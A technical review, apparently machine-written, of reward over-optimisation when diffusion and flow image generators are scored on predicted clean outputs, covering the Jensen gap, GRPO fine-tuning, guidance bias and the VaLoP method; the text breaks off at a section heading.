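# Reward over-optimisation through predicted clean outputs in multi-step generation

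## How multi-step generators work and what it means to reward them

Diffusion and flow models build an image over many steps. Partway through, the finished image can be predicted from the half-finished one, and a scoring program can rate that prediction. Training on this score favours half-finished images whose predictions score highly, but the finished images turn out no better than before, and sometimes worse.

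### From noise to image

Flow matching is the training method behind many current image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 among them. It starts from a real image x_0 and a sample x_1 of pure Gaussian noise of the same size, and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

Time t runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (clean image) during generation. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) sets out the recipe in two parts: choose a path between noise and data, as the formula does, then fit a neural network to the velocity along that path. Here the velocity is simply x_1 − x_0, and training minimises the average squared error

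‖(x_1 − x_0) − v(x_t, t, c)‖²

where v is the network's output and c is the text prompt. The network receives the mixture x_t, never the two ingredients separately.

To generate a sample, the sampler starts from random noise and follows the path back. It repeatedly evaluates the network and takes a short step against the velocity (x_{t−Δt} = x_t − Δt·v) until t reaches 0. The unfinished sample x_t between two steps is called an intermediate state.

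The same network also gives a prediction of the finished image at any moment. If v were exactly x_1 − x_0, then

x_t − t·v = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1 − t·x_1 + t·x_0 = x_0

so one subtraction would jump straight to the end. The result of that subtraction, with the network's actual v, is the predicted clean output. It costs almost nothing, because the sampler has already computed v in order to take its next step (models that work in a compressed space also need a pass through a decoder). Older diffusion models mix signal and noise in other proportions and train the network to predict the noise, but the same rearrangement works for them.

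An ordinary sampling step moves the sample partway towards the predicted clean output. In *VaLoP*, Kim (2026) writes the result of a step from time t to a lower noise level s as (s/t)·x_t + (1 − s/t)·(predicted clean output). The sampler then evaluates the network again and gets a new prediction, so the target shifts during generation.

### The average and the sample

The network cannot predict x_0 exactly from x_t, because many different pairs of image and noise produce the same mixture. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) points out that the network therefore models the expectation over all the possibilities, which is the best prediction under squared error. For an ideal network, x_t − t·v is thus the average of all clean images compatible with x_t. This average is the posterior mean, and Tweedie's formula is the identity that gives it in one step.

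As a toy example, suppose an "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal chance. The posterior mean is then tanh((1 − t)·x_t / t²). At t = 0.9, a state of x_t = 0.5 gives a prediction of about 0.06, a value that no finished output can take. At t = 0.3, the same x_t gives 0.999, because there is little doubt left that the output will be +1.

A posterior sample, by contrast, is one clean output drawn at random from those compatible with x_t. In the toy case it is always −1 or +1. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) notes that the usual way to get one, which takes more computation, is to run a sampler from x_t onwards with fresh random noise at each step, since the deterministic sampler returns the same output every time. A deterministic run to the end (a completion) gives a finished image that a reward model can score, but it is only one of the many that x_t allows.

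*Exact Posterior Score Estimation for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) compared averaged and single outputs on small images of faces and everyday objects, reconstructed from partial measurements. A single network call at high noise, which estimates the average directly, recovered most of the pixel-accuracy gain from averaging ten full samples, with a thousand times fewer network evaluations. Both averages were more accurate pixel by pixel than a single sample, but did worse on measures of perceptual quality and resemblance to the real image distribution. The reward for an average may therefore differ from the average reward for the finished images it represents.

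### Reward models

A reward model is a learned or hand-written function that gives an output a score meant to track what people want. Two learned reward models appear throughout the literature on image generation.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained PickScore on data from a web app in which users typed a prompt, received two images and picked the better one. PickScore converts the prompt and an image into vectors, and the score is their inner product multiplied by a learned scale. Training on 583,747 examples from the app raised the scores of chosen images relative to rejected ones. On unseen examples, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time, so it still gets many choices wrong. Human experts matched the user's choice 68.0% of the time, and random guessing 56.8%. The comparison with experts slightly favours the model, because the experts were friends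 and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 136,892 comparisons from trained annotators. Their loss for each pair is −log σ(f(better) − f(worse)), where f is the score and σ is the logistic function, so training widens the gap between the preferred image's score and the other's.

Both models learned from finished images because, according to Xu and colleagues, people cannot mark a correct preference until the image is completely denoised. They also scored one-step predictions along a 40-step generation. The scores were low for every image through the first 15 steps. Better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but only after step 30 did the scores generally separate good images from bad. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement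 Learning* (2025) also describes one-step predictions as often inaccurate at high noise.

Some reward models are trained on noisy images instead of clean ones. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) adds noise to both images of a labelled pair and trains a reward model on the noisy versions. The assumed uncertainty of the comparison depends on the noise level. The labels still come from people looking at clean images.

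### Generation as a series of decisions

Researchers train generators on such scores using methods from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that were rewarded. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats denoising as a multi-step decision process. The state is the prompt, the current time and x_t. The action is the next, slightly cleaner sample x_{t−1}, and the policy is the generator, treated as a probability distribution over next samples. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is the score of the finished image.

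*VGGRPO* (2026) explains the computational advantage of this view. Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image under the whole chain, but each step is a draw from a Gaussian, so its probability has an exact formula. Training can therefore make each step more or less likely without needing the gradient of the reward model.

Flow models posed an obstacle, since their sampler is deterministic and leaves nothing to explore after the initial noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced it with a random sampler that injects noise at every step yet keeps the same distribution of x_t at every time. They then applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced for mathematical reasoning in language models. GRPO generates a group of images for one prompt and compares each with its siblings:

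A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four images with rewards 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 get advantages A_i of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the first image more likely and those that led to the last less likely. Clipping limits how far one update can shift a step's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from the original model.

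Every step of a trajectory receives the same A_i. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes this final-only reward as part of the standard formulation. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) illustrate its weakness with an early step that sets an object's colour wrongly and a later step that repairs it. The final image scores well, so training reinforces the mistake as well as the repair. Equal credit is cruder still because early steps mostly determine layout and late steps mostly determine texture. *TDM-R1* (2026) raises the same problem for few-step generators, where assigning the endpoint's score to the whole path biases the rewards of the intermediate steps.

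The other reason to want a signal sooner is to save computation. Each score requires a full run of the generator, and training needs many scores. Liu and colleagues cut the generator runs used for training from 40 steps to 10, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Using 5 steps gave no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed training.

Scoring every intermediate state would help assign credit to individual steps, and would also save computation in methods that can stop early or discard weak candidates. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) trains an add-on that predicts the final reward directly from noisy states. The more common shortcut is to pass the predicted clean output to an ordinary reward model. Savani and colleagues base their per-step training on such scores but don't maximise them directly, because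 they argue that this would favour "high-scoring intermediary Tweedie estimates instead of a high-scoring final image".

### When a rising score stops meaning better output

Reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, means raising a measured score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect in language models. The researchers needed far more preference labels than they could buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human labellers to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

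The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised distribution has moved from the original. The constant α is the early gain per unit of distance, β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows, and the peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then fit data up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a slightly different curve, d·(α − β·log d). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked higher and at a larger d.

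Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to optimisation pushing outputs away from the proxy's training data, into a region where its scores are no longer reliable. For instance, a proxy trained on comparisons in which longer answers won may keep rewarding length well after it stops being useful. They conclude this because a proxy equal to true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise would not produce a fall. Selecting high scores would partly select lucky noise, so true quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise.

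*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the same gold-model design to show that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far one may optimise with a given amount of preference data. They derive that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and when data is the limit, doubling the gain requires increasing the comparisons from M to M⁴. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this well (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though a plain log M fits almost as well (0.990).

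Image generators show the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test in which an object detector checks counts, colours and positions. Accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 whether or not they penalised KL divergence from the original model. DeQA, an image-quality metric not used in the reward, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, image quality stayed high, but different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

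The two groups disagree about what the penalty does. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this result could depend on hyperparameters. Liu and colleagues found that a well-tuned penalty preserved quality and reached the same reward as training without one, but took longer to train. The settings differ too much (text and a learned proxy versus images and an object detector) for one result to refute the other.

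In all these experiments, the optimised score was for a finished output, so the error came from the difference between the reward and what people want. Scoring a predicted clean output adds a second source of error, even with a perfect reward model, because the prediction can differ from what the generator goes on to produce.

### Maximising reward while staying close

The usual compromise is to ask for high reward and charge for distance from the original model. Write p for the original distribution of finished outputs and q for the new one. The task is then to choose q so as to maximise

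E_q[r(x_0)] − (1/λ)·KL(q ‖ p)

where λ sets how much reward counts against closeness. The answer has a closed form, the reward-tilted distribution:

p_tilt(x_0) = p(x_0)·exp(λ·r(x_0)) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Substituting p_tilt turns the objective into (1/λ)·(log Z − KL(q ‖ p_tilt)), which is largest when the remaining divergence is zero, that is, when q equals p_tilt.

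With λ = 2, an output that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of e², about 7.4, in relative probability. As λ approaches zero, the distribution approaches that of the original model p, and as λ grows, it concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that p can produce. The formula does not protect against a bad reward model, because it boosts an output with an undeserved high score as much as one that deserves that score. It does define a fixed target, which Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) use in *Are we really tilting?* as the benchmark for guidance, the practice of pushing a fixed generator towards higher reward while it samples. They ask how far the guided outputs depart from that target.

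Hitting that target step by step requires knowing how promising each intermediate state is. Kim gives the tilted distribution at time t as the original distribution of x_t multiplied by exp(λ·V_t(x_t)), where

V_t(x_t) = (1/λ)·log E[exp(λ·r(x_0)) | x_t]

For small reward scales, V_t reduces to E[r(x_0) | x_t], the expected score of the finished output, which is the value of the state. This expectation is an average over posterior samples, so estimating it directly requires finishing and scoring many outputs from every intermediate state. Scoring a single predicted clean output is a substitute that takes less computation.

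## Why a prediction's score differs from the finished output's score

Replacing the value of a state with the score of one predicted clean output takes two approximations, which Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, write out as a chain:

(1/λ)·log E[exp(λ·r(x_0)) | x_t] ≈ E[r(x_0) | x_t] ≈ r(E[x_0 | x_t])

The first approximation drops the exponential. Kim gives the resulting error as (λ/2)·Var[r(x_0) | x_t] to leading order, which is small if λ is small or if the compatible outputs all score about the same. The second approximation averages the finished outputs and scores the result once, instead of scoring each output and averaging the scores.

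Scoring the predicted image in place of the finished one can fail for three reasons. The prediction is an average of possible finished images, and its score can differ from the average of their scores. The averaged image may also look unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Finally, the average is based on one way of finishing the image, and the generator may use another.

### The score of an average

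In the earlier toy case, a clean output is −1 or +1 with equal chance. If the reward is 1 − x², every finished output scores 0 whatever the generator does, so every state has a value of 0. At t = 0.5 the posterior mean is tanh(2x_t), so the predicted score is 1 − tanh²(2x_t). At x_t = 0 both outcomes are equally likely, the posterior mean is 0, and the predicted score is 1. The predicted score falls to about 0.42 at x_t = 0.5 and to 0.07 at x_t = 1, where +1 is almost certain.

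An optimiser that follows the predicted score therefore pushes the state towards 0. The predicted score can rise from 0.07 to 1 only because the outcome has become undecided, while the finished outputs still score 0. The error also occurs without an optimiser. The predicted score averages about 0.45 over the states that an ordinary sampler passes through at t = 0.5.

The error does harm because it varies between states and can be larger than a real difference in their rewards. A constant error would be harmless, since an optimiser only compares states. Suppose the reward is 1 − x² + 0.1x, so that +1 scores 0.1 and −1 scores −0.1. Steering towards +1 would then increase the reward.

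| x_t (at t = 0.5) | Posterior mean | Predicted score, reward 1 − x² | Average finished score | Predicted score, reward 1 − x² + 0.1x | Average finished score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.096 |

With the second reward, the predicted score ranks the three states in reverse order of their real reward. An optimiser that starts at x_t = 1 and increases the predicted score loses nearly all of the real reward.

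Other rewards cause the opposite error. If the reward is x², every finished output scores 1, but the predicted score is tanh²(2x_t), which is always too low, and lowest at x_t = 0. An optimiser then favours states that make one outcome likely early, again without raising the finished output's score. By Jensen's inequality, the predicted score is too high when the reward curves downwards and too low when it curves upwards. The difference between E[r(x_0) | x_t] and r(E[x_0 | x_t]) is called the Jensen gap.

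### How large the gap can be

The size of the gap depends on how sharply the reward curves and how uncertain the output still is. Suppose the reward is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Write m for the posterior mean and Σ for the posterior covariance, the matrix that describes how the compatible clean outputs spread around m. Smoothness limits how far the reward can stray from its tangent at m:

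|r(x_0) − r(m) − ∇r(m)·(x_0 − m)| ≤ (L/2)·‖x_0 − m‖²

Now average over the compatible outputs. The term with the gradient drops out, because x_0 − m averages to zero. The average of ‖x_0 − m‖² is the trace of Σ, the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. This leaves

|E[r(x_0) | x_t] − r(m)| ≤ (L/2)·tr(Σ)

Ding, Zhong and colleagues derive the upper half of this bound in *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026), and applying the same argument to −r gives the lower half. In the toy case, L is 2 and the posterior variance is 1 − tanh²(2x_t), so the bound equals the error. For images, the bound is probably very loose, because the trace adds up the uncertainty in every pixel, including pixels that hardly affect the score.

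A real network also gets the average slightly wrong. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) account for this error in *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* with a second term, K·‖x̂_0 − m‖, where x̂_0 is the network's prediction, m is the true average, and K is the most the reward can change per unit of distance. Better training of the generator can shrink this term but not the Jensen gap, which remains even if the network is perfect.

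The gap vanishes when the reward is linear, since L is then 0, and when the posterior is narrow, as it usually is late in generation. Ren and colleagues show that the bound shrinks on average as noise falls. By the law of total covariance, the uncertainty before a step equals the average uncertainty left after it plus the amount the step resolves, so the expected trace of Σ cannot rise.

That result holds on average over ordinary sampling, but an optimiser samples differently. In the toy case, x_t = 0 leaves the final output completely undecided at every noise level, yet its predicted score is 1 even at t = 0.1. An unguided sampler would have to deviate by nine standard deviations to land there at that point. But if guidance has held the state near 0 since the earlier steps, the state still gets the full predicted score.

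Guidance can avoid this problem by using the expected reward, E[r(x_0) | x_t], directly. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) takes this approach and proves that, under mild conditions, its guidance raises the expected reward from any starting state. Guidance that increases r(E[x_0 | x_t]) instead cannot have the same guarantee, because it can lower the expected reward, as the table shows.

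### Images outside the reward model's training data

A learned reward model may not give a meaningful score at 0, even though the formula 1 − x² has a definite value there. Suppose the model's training data contained only the outputs −1 and +1, both with a score of 0. The functions 1 − x², x² − 1 and plain 0 would all fit these data perfectly. At x_t = 0 they would predict scores of 1, −1 and 0, and the data give no reason to prefer any of these.

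Image reward models have much the same problem. PickScore and ImageReward learned from finished pictures, whereas an average over many different images is blurred. This problem is distinct from the Jensen gap, though both affect the same score. A person could correctly judge a blurred average to be a bad picture, but that judgement would still poorly predict the quality of the sharp pictures to come. A reward model may also misjudge the blurred picture itself.

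Xu and colleagues found that early scores were low for every image. To the extent that blur causes these low scores, maximising early scores would favour states whose predictions already look sharp, whether or not the finished images are better. This would be the x² case above, in which the optimiser rewards early commitment.

Some methods apply the gradient of the predicted score only after the noise has fallen. In *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) combine such gradients with repeated selection among several candidates. When they steer towards a higher aesthetic score, they select candidates by predicted score during the first 40% of the schedule but add no gradient until later. With PickScore, they add the gradient from the start, because following a complex prompt can require changes to the layout. The reward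 model is therefore least reliable during the noisiest steps, when the most important choices are made. Ding and colleagues, who train robot controllers, guide only the last few denoising steps, partly so that their learned scoring function receives fewer unfamiliar inputs.

Giving the reward model something other than a blurred prediction can cause the same problem. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that methods that translate noisy states into a reward model's input format also produce inputs unlike the model's training images, and that correcting this can require extensive retraining.

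A model trained directly on noisy states doesn't face unfamiliar inputs, but those states still contain less information about the final image than clean ones do. *DRM* (2026) tested such a model on human preference data and found that its accuracy fell as noise rose, although the paper describes the model as robust. Some of this loss is unavoidable because a very noisy state determines little about the final image, so even a perfect value function would score all such states nearly the same.

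### A different way of finishing

The posterior mean is the average of posterior samples, which are the outputs that a perfect generator would produce from x_t with fresh noise at each step. If generation continues differently, the finished output's expected score can differ from the prediction's score even when the reward is linear and the Jensen gap is zero.

In the toy case with reward r(x) = x, the posterior mean at t = 0.5 and x_t = 0.1 is tanh(0.2), so the predicted score is about 0.2. A sampler that adds fresh noise ends at +1 about 60% of the time and at −1 otherwise, so its average score is also about 0.2. A deterministic sampler that starts from the same state never crosses zero, so it always ends at +1 and scores 1 instead of the predicted 0.2.

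Kim calculates the effect on gradients for Gaussian data with standard deviation 1 and a linear reward. The gradient through a single deterministic path is larger than the gradient of the expected score by a factor of √((1 − t)² + t²)/(1 − t), which is about 1.4 at t = 0.5 and about 9 at t = 0.9. This difference matters for methods that finish the image before scoring it. For example, Savani and colleagues can replace the one-step prediction with five smaller deterministic steps during training.

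Text-to-image generators add a further complication. Most of them use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

v = v_without + ω·(v_with − v_without)

Kim uses ω = 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. With the guided velocity, x_t − t·v is no longer the posterior mean, the average of the clean images compatible with x_t. If it were, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to x_t would be symmetric, but Kim found the corresponding matrix for the guided velocity to be strongly asymmetric.

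Learned value models also make assumptions about the finished output. StitchVM, the model from *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, joins the early layers of a generator to the later layers of a reward model and predicts scores directly from noisy states. It is trained on existing images with added noise, so it learns the expected score of images from that dataset. According to the paper, this matches the expected score of the generator's own outputs only if the generator is exact. Fine-tuning the generator on a reward moves it further from the original data, so value estimates made for the old version gradually become outdated.

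### Errors by noise level in a small test

Jain and colleagues measured these errors on two-dimensional problems, where a small diffusion model with 100 denoising steps can be run many times with little compute. They first trained the model on a mixture of Gaussians and compared its one-step predictions with true data points. The predictions were fairly accurate near the end of generation but, they write, "devolve into random predictions" towards the noisiest step. Part of the distance between predictions and data points is unavoidable, because at high noise even a perfect average lies far from any particular data point.

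In a second, more direct test, they ran the generator 1,000 times from each noisy state to estimate the true value, including the exponential from the start of the chain. They compared this with the score of the one-step prediction and with the score of a single complete run of a deterministic sampler. Both estimates had high bias and high variance, even though the second scored a finished image, and both generally got worse as noise increased.

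One of their test problems shows how much the quantities in the chain can differ. Eight clusters sit on a circle of radius 4, and the reward at their centres rises from 1.5 to 12 in equal steps. All eight are equally likely at the start of generation. Counting only the cluster centres, the average reward is 6.75, while the exponential version of the value is about 10.2. The posterior mean is the middle of the circle, where there are no data and the reward is about −77.

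In this problem the predicted score is far too low, the opposite of the 1 − x² case. Dropping the exponential alone also produces a gap of about 3.4, so a single run would be biased even if it were a perfect posterior sample. The measured bias therefore combines the effects of both approximations, and its size depends heavily on this unusually steep reward.

### What the one-step gradient misses

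Many methods use the gradient of the predicted score, and this can be wrong even where the score itself is nearly right. Kim's analysis begins with an exact formula for the gradient of the true value V_t(x_t) = E[r(x_0) | x_t]:

∇V_t(x_t) = ((1 − t)/t²)·Cov[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t]

The covariance is taken over all clean outputs compatible with x_t. If the higher-scoring outputs tend to lie in a certain direction, moving x_t in that direction raises the value. The proof uses the gradient of log p(x_0 | x_t) with respect to x_t, which is ((1 − t)/t²)·(x_0 − m). A small move in x_t therefore makes outputs in that direction from the mean m more likely. Multiplying the gradient by the reward and averaging over the posterior gives the formula.

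The gradient of the one-step score has the same form, except that a straight-line approximation r̄ replaces the reward. This line (in many dimensions, a plane) is the tangent to the reward at the posterior mean. The error is therefore

∇r(m) − ∇V_t = −((1 − t)/t²)·Cov[x_0, r(x_0) − r̄(x_0) | x_t]

where both gradients on the left are with respect to x_t. The one-step estimate misses whatever part of the reward is not linear across the outputs that are still possible. In the toy case with reward 1 − x², both outputs score 0, so the true covariance and the true gradient are zero. The tangent at the posterior mean slopes downwards, however, and at x_t = 0.5 the one-step gradient is about −1.28. All of that push towards 0 is error.

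A value model trained on a dataset has a different error, equal to the covariance under the dataset minus the covariance under the generator. At low noise, the state largely determines the output, so the two covariances are nearly equal. At high noise, the state constrains the output very little, and the gradient points toward images that score well in the dataset rather than among the generator's own outputs.

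Kim tested both predictions on a mixture of three Gaussians with a known value function. The one-step gradient became less accurate as noise increased, and following it pulled samples in the rewarded cluster towards its centre. Kim deliberately trained the value model on data in which the rewarded cluster was rarer and slightly displaced. The model's gradient was least accurate at the highest noise, and too few samples ended up in the rewarded cluster.

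Nobody knows the true value for a large image generator, so Kim measured how much one guided step helped on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Kim took 16 states from each of four noise bands, nudged each one a small distance along the guidance direction, finished the image eight times with fresh noise, and measured the change in HPSv2, another learned model of human preferences. At high noise, both the one-step gradient and StitchVM raised the HPSv2 score less than half as much as at low noise.

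This fits the theory but does not isolate the error, because even the true gradient shrinks towards zero at very high noise, so a perfect step might also gain less there. Comparing methods at the same noise level gives better evidence, and in that comparison the gradient Kim proposes did best at intermediate noise.

### Looking one step ahead

Kim's method, VaLoP, reads the value at a slightly later and less noisy state. From x_t it takes one trial step to noise level s = 0.6t, and computes the gradient g_s of StitchVM's value there. It then uses the chain rule to work out how x_t itself should move:

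g = (s/t)·g_s + (1 − s/t)·Dᵀ·g_s

D is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted clean output with respect to x_t. Setting s = t gives the ordinary gradient of the value model. Setting s = 0 gives the gradient of the one-step score if the value model agrees with the reward on clean images. Between these two settings, lowering s reduces the mismatch between dataset and generator because the state is less noisy, but it increases the error from relying on the average because the trial step is longer.

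On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, scores were best with s between 0.6t and 0.8t and fell as s moved outside that range in either direction. The chain-rule correction raised scores more than the lookahead alone did. In one comparison, HPSv2 was 0.358 without the lookahead, 0.365 with the lookahead but no correction, and 0.382 with both. The correction requires a backward pass through the generator at every step, so Kim also made a variant, VaLoP-Fast, in which a small network is trained to predict the correction.

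The table gives results for the same generator on 200 prompts, with HPSv2 as the reward. PickScore, ImageReward and GenEval are held-out metrics.

| Method | HPSv2 (reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.286 | 22.65 | 0.987 | 0.694 | – |
| One-step gradient | 0.361 | 23.54 | 1.130 | 0.711 | 54.5 |
| StitchVM | 0.366 | 23.28 | 1.302 | 0.647 | 17.8 |
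| VaLoP | 0.382 | 23.77 | 1.332 | 0.726 | 30.4 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 0.387 | 23.72 | 1.333 | 0.702 | 15.4 |

StitchVM raised the reward but made the generator worse at following GenEval's instructions about objects, counts and positions. VaLoP improved all four metrics and raised the target reward more than both older methods for all three generators and all three rewards in the study. In simulated robot tasks on the LIBERO benchmark, where a learned critic scores actions instead of images, VaLoP raised the average success rate from 61.4% to 66.3%, while the best earlier methods reached 65.7%.

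Better gradients did not stop over-optimisation at high guidance strength. In a test with smaller images, raising StitchVM's strength from 400 to 800 left HPSv2 at 0.417 while ImageReward fell from 1.408 to 1.265. When Kim raised VaLoP's strength from 150 to 400, HPSv2 rose from 0.428 to 0.437 and ImageReward fell from 1.526 to 1.438. Across the strengths tested, VaLoP's lowest HPSv2 score was still higher than StitchVM's highest.

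The choice of reward also mattered. When the reward was CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, VaLoP raised the CLIP score from 28.80 to 35.98 and GenEval from 0.694 to 0.725. But HPSv2 fell from 0.286 to 0.266 and PickScore from 22.65 to 22.08. StitchVM did worse on HPSv2 and PickScore, at 0.248 and 21.66. VaLoP's more accurate gradient thus reduced the damage to these held-out metrics, but some would probably remain even with a perfect gradient, because CLIP doesn't measure how good the image looks.

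## Steering at sampling time with predicted outputs

Most guidance methods score predicted clean outputs during sampling. Some push the intermediate state in the direction that raises this score. Others generate several candidate states and keep those whose predictions score highest.

### The gradient-guidance loop

Gradient guidance repeats four operations at every noise level:

1. **Predict.** The generator computes v, and x_t − t·v gives the predicted clean output.
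2. **Score.** The reward model rates the prediction as if it were a finished image.
3. **Differentiate.** Backpropagation through the reward model and then through the generator gives g, the direction in which a small change to x_t raises the score fastest.
4. **Nudge.** The sampler takes its ordinary step and adds η·g, where η sets the strength.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*. The method is called "training-free" because the reward model can be any network trained on clean images. The older method, classifier guidance, requires a separate classifier trained on noisy images.

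In the toy case with reward 1 − x², a nudge with η = 0.1 at t = 0.5 moves the state from 0.5 to 0.37. This raises the predicted score from 0.42 to 0.60, but every finished output still scores 0.

Shen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions from optimisation theory, a gradient step of the right size lowers the loss on the prediction (the loss acts as a negative reward). In their experiments, the loss oscillated at high noise and then fell quickly. The loop is therefore good at raising the predicted score, so it is important that this is the right score to raise.

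### Exact steering and the one-sample substitute

To sample exactly from the reward-tilted distribution, the push has to follow the gradient of log h_t, where

h_t(x) = E[exp(λ·r(x_0)) | x_t = x]

h_t is again the exponential form of the value, since log h_t = λ·V_t. Practical methods estimate it by drawing k posterior samples and averaging exp(λ·r) over them. Dandapanthula and Boffi asked how much damage is caused just by using this estimate in place of the exact h_t. They used a case that can be solved on paper, with Gaussian data and the quadratic reward r(x) = −‖x − a‖², which is highest at the point a. This case has no neural reward model to exploit and no error in the generator.

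Their main formulas use k = 1, a single random posterior sample rather than the posterior mean. With one sample, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the push is λ times the gradient of that sample's reward. The exact push averages reward gradients over posterior samples, weighting each by exp(λ·r). High-scoring samples lie closer to a, where the quadratic reward is flatter, so this weighting makes the push weaker. If v is the posterior variance, the one-sample push is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λv.

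For this reward, the posterior mean would give the same average push as a random sample, because the gradient of a quadratic is linear. In general, the two differ. With the reward 1 − x² in the toy case, every posterior sample scores 0 and gives no push, while the posterior mean gives a false push towards 0 because of the Jensen gap. Over-concentration from using too few samples is therefore a separate problem.

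The size of the effect depends on s, which is λ times the variance of the original data. The "pull" is the fraction of the distance from the original mean to a that guidance moves the mean:

- Exact steering has a pull of 2s/(1 + 2s) and leaves a fraction 1/(1 + 2s) of the original variance.
- One-sample steering has a pull of √(πs)·e^(−s)·erfi(√s) and leaves a fraction e^(−2s), where erfi is the imaginary error function.

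| s | Pull, exact | Pull, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

The substitute is nearly right when guidance is weak. At s = 1, it moves the mean past the reward's optimum and leaves less than half the correct variance. At s = 3, the outputs are almost identical.

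Guidance towards a can overshoot a because it aims the average of the possible outputs at a, but the sampler then follows a deterministic path that ends further out than the average. Methods that run this path to its end and differentiate the finished output's reward avoid the overshoot, but Dandapanthula and Boffi show that they can still lose too much variance. With λ = 1 and a data variance of 1, such a method has a pull of 0.96 and leaves only 0.2% of the variance.

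Lowering λ does not fix the one-sample method either, because no single value corrects both the pull and the remaining variance. At s = 1, multiplying λ by 0.44 would restore the correct pull of 0.67, but the remaining variance would be 0.41 instead of the correct 0.33.

### Why more samples help so little

With more posterior samples, the method can give more weight to the better ones, as exact steering does, but it can only choose among the samples it has drawn. For k draws from a Gaussian, the furthest draw in any given direction lies on average at most √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 2.0 for 8 draws and 2.9 for 64, so eight times the computation raises it by about 40%.

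The error that steering must correct grows in proportion to the distance between the posterior mean and a. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the finished outputs under k-sample steering stay within a constant times √(log k) of those under one-sample steering. If exact steering would move the outputs much further than that, the number of samples needed grows exponentially. A few samples may still be enough when the correction is small, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on how much they can help.

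One test used a two-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 0.5 in each direction, λ = 3, and an optimum 2.5 units from the mean. According to the formulas, the mean of the exact distribution is 1.9 units from the original mean towards the optimum, and the one-sample mean is 3.1 units in the same direction, past the optimum. Increasing k made no visible difference.

### Damping the reward

Since the one-sample push is too strong by a known factor, dividing by that factor corrects it. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace the constant λ with

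λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λ·v_t), where v_t = σ²t²/(t² + (1 − t)²σ²)

Here σ² is the data variance and v_t is the posterior variance at time t. With λ = 1 and σ = 1, the strength is 0.33 at the start of generation, 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.98 at t = 0.1. Guidance is weak while the output is still uncertain and reaches full strength only when little uncertainty is left. The schedule requires no extra computation.

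When the data is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and the reward is quadratic, damping recovers the reward-tilted distribution exactly. In other cases it is an approximation, and σ has to be tuned by hand. On a reward with two peaks, one-sample steering clustered the outputs too tightly around both peaks, and damping only partly restored the spread.

### Distant modes and best-of-n

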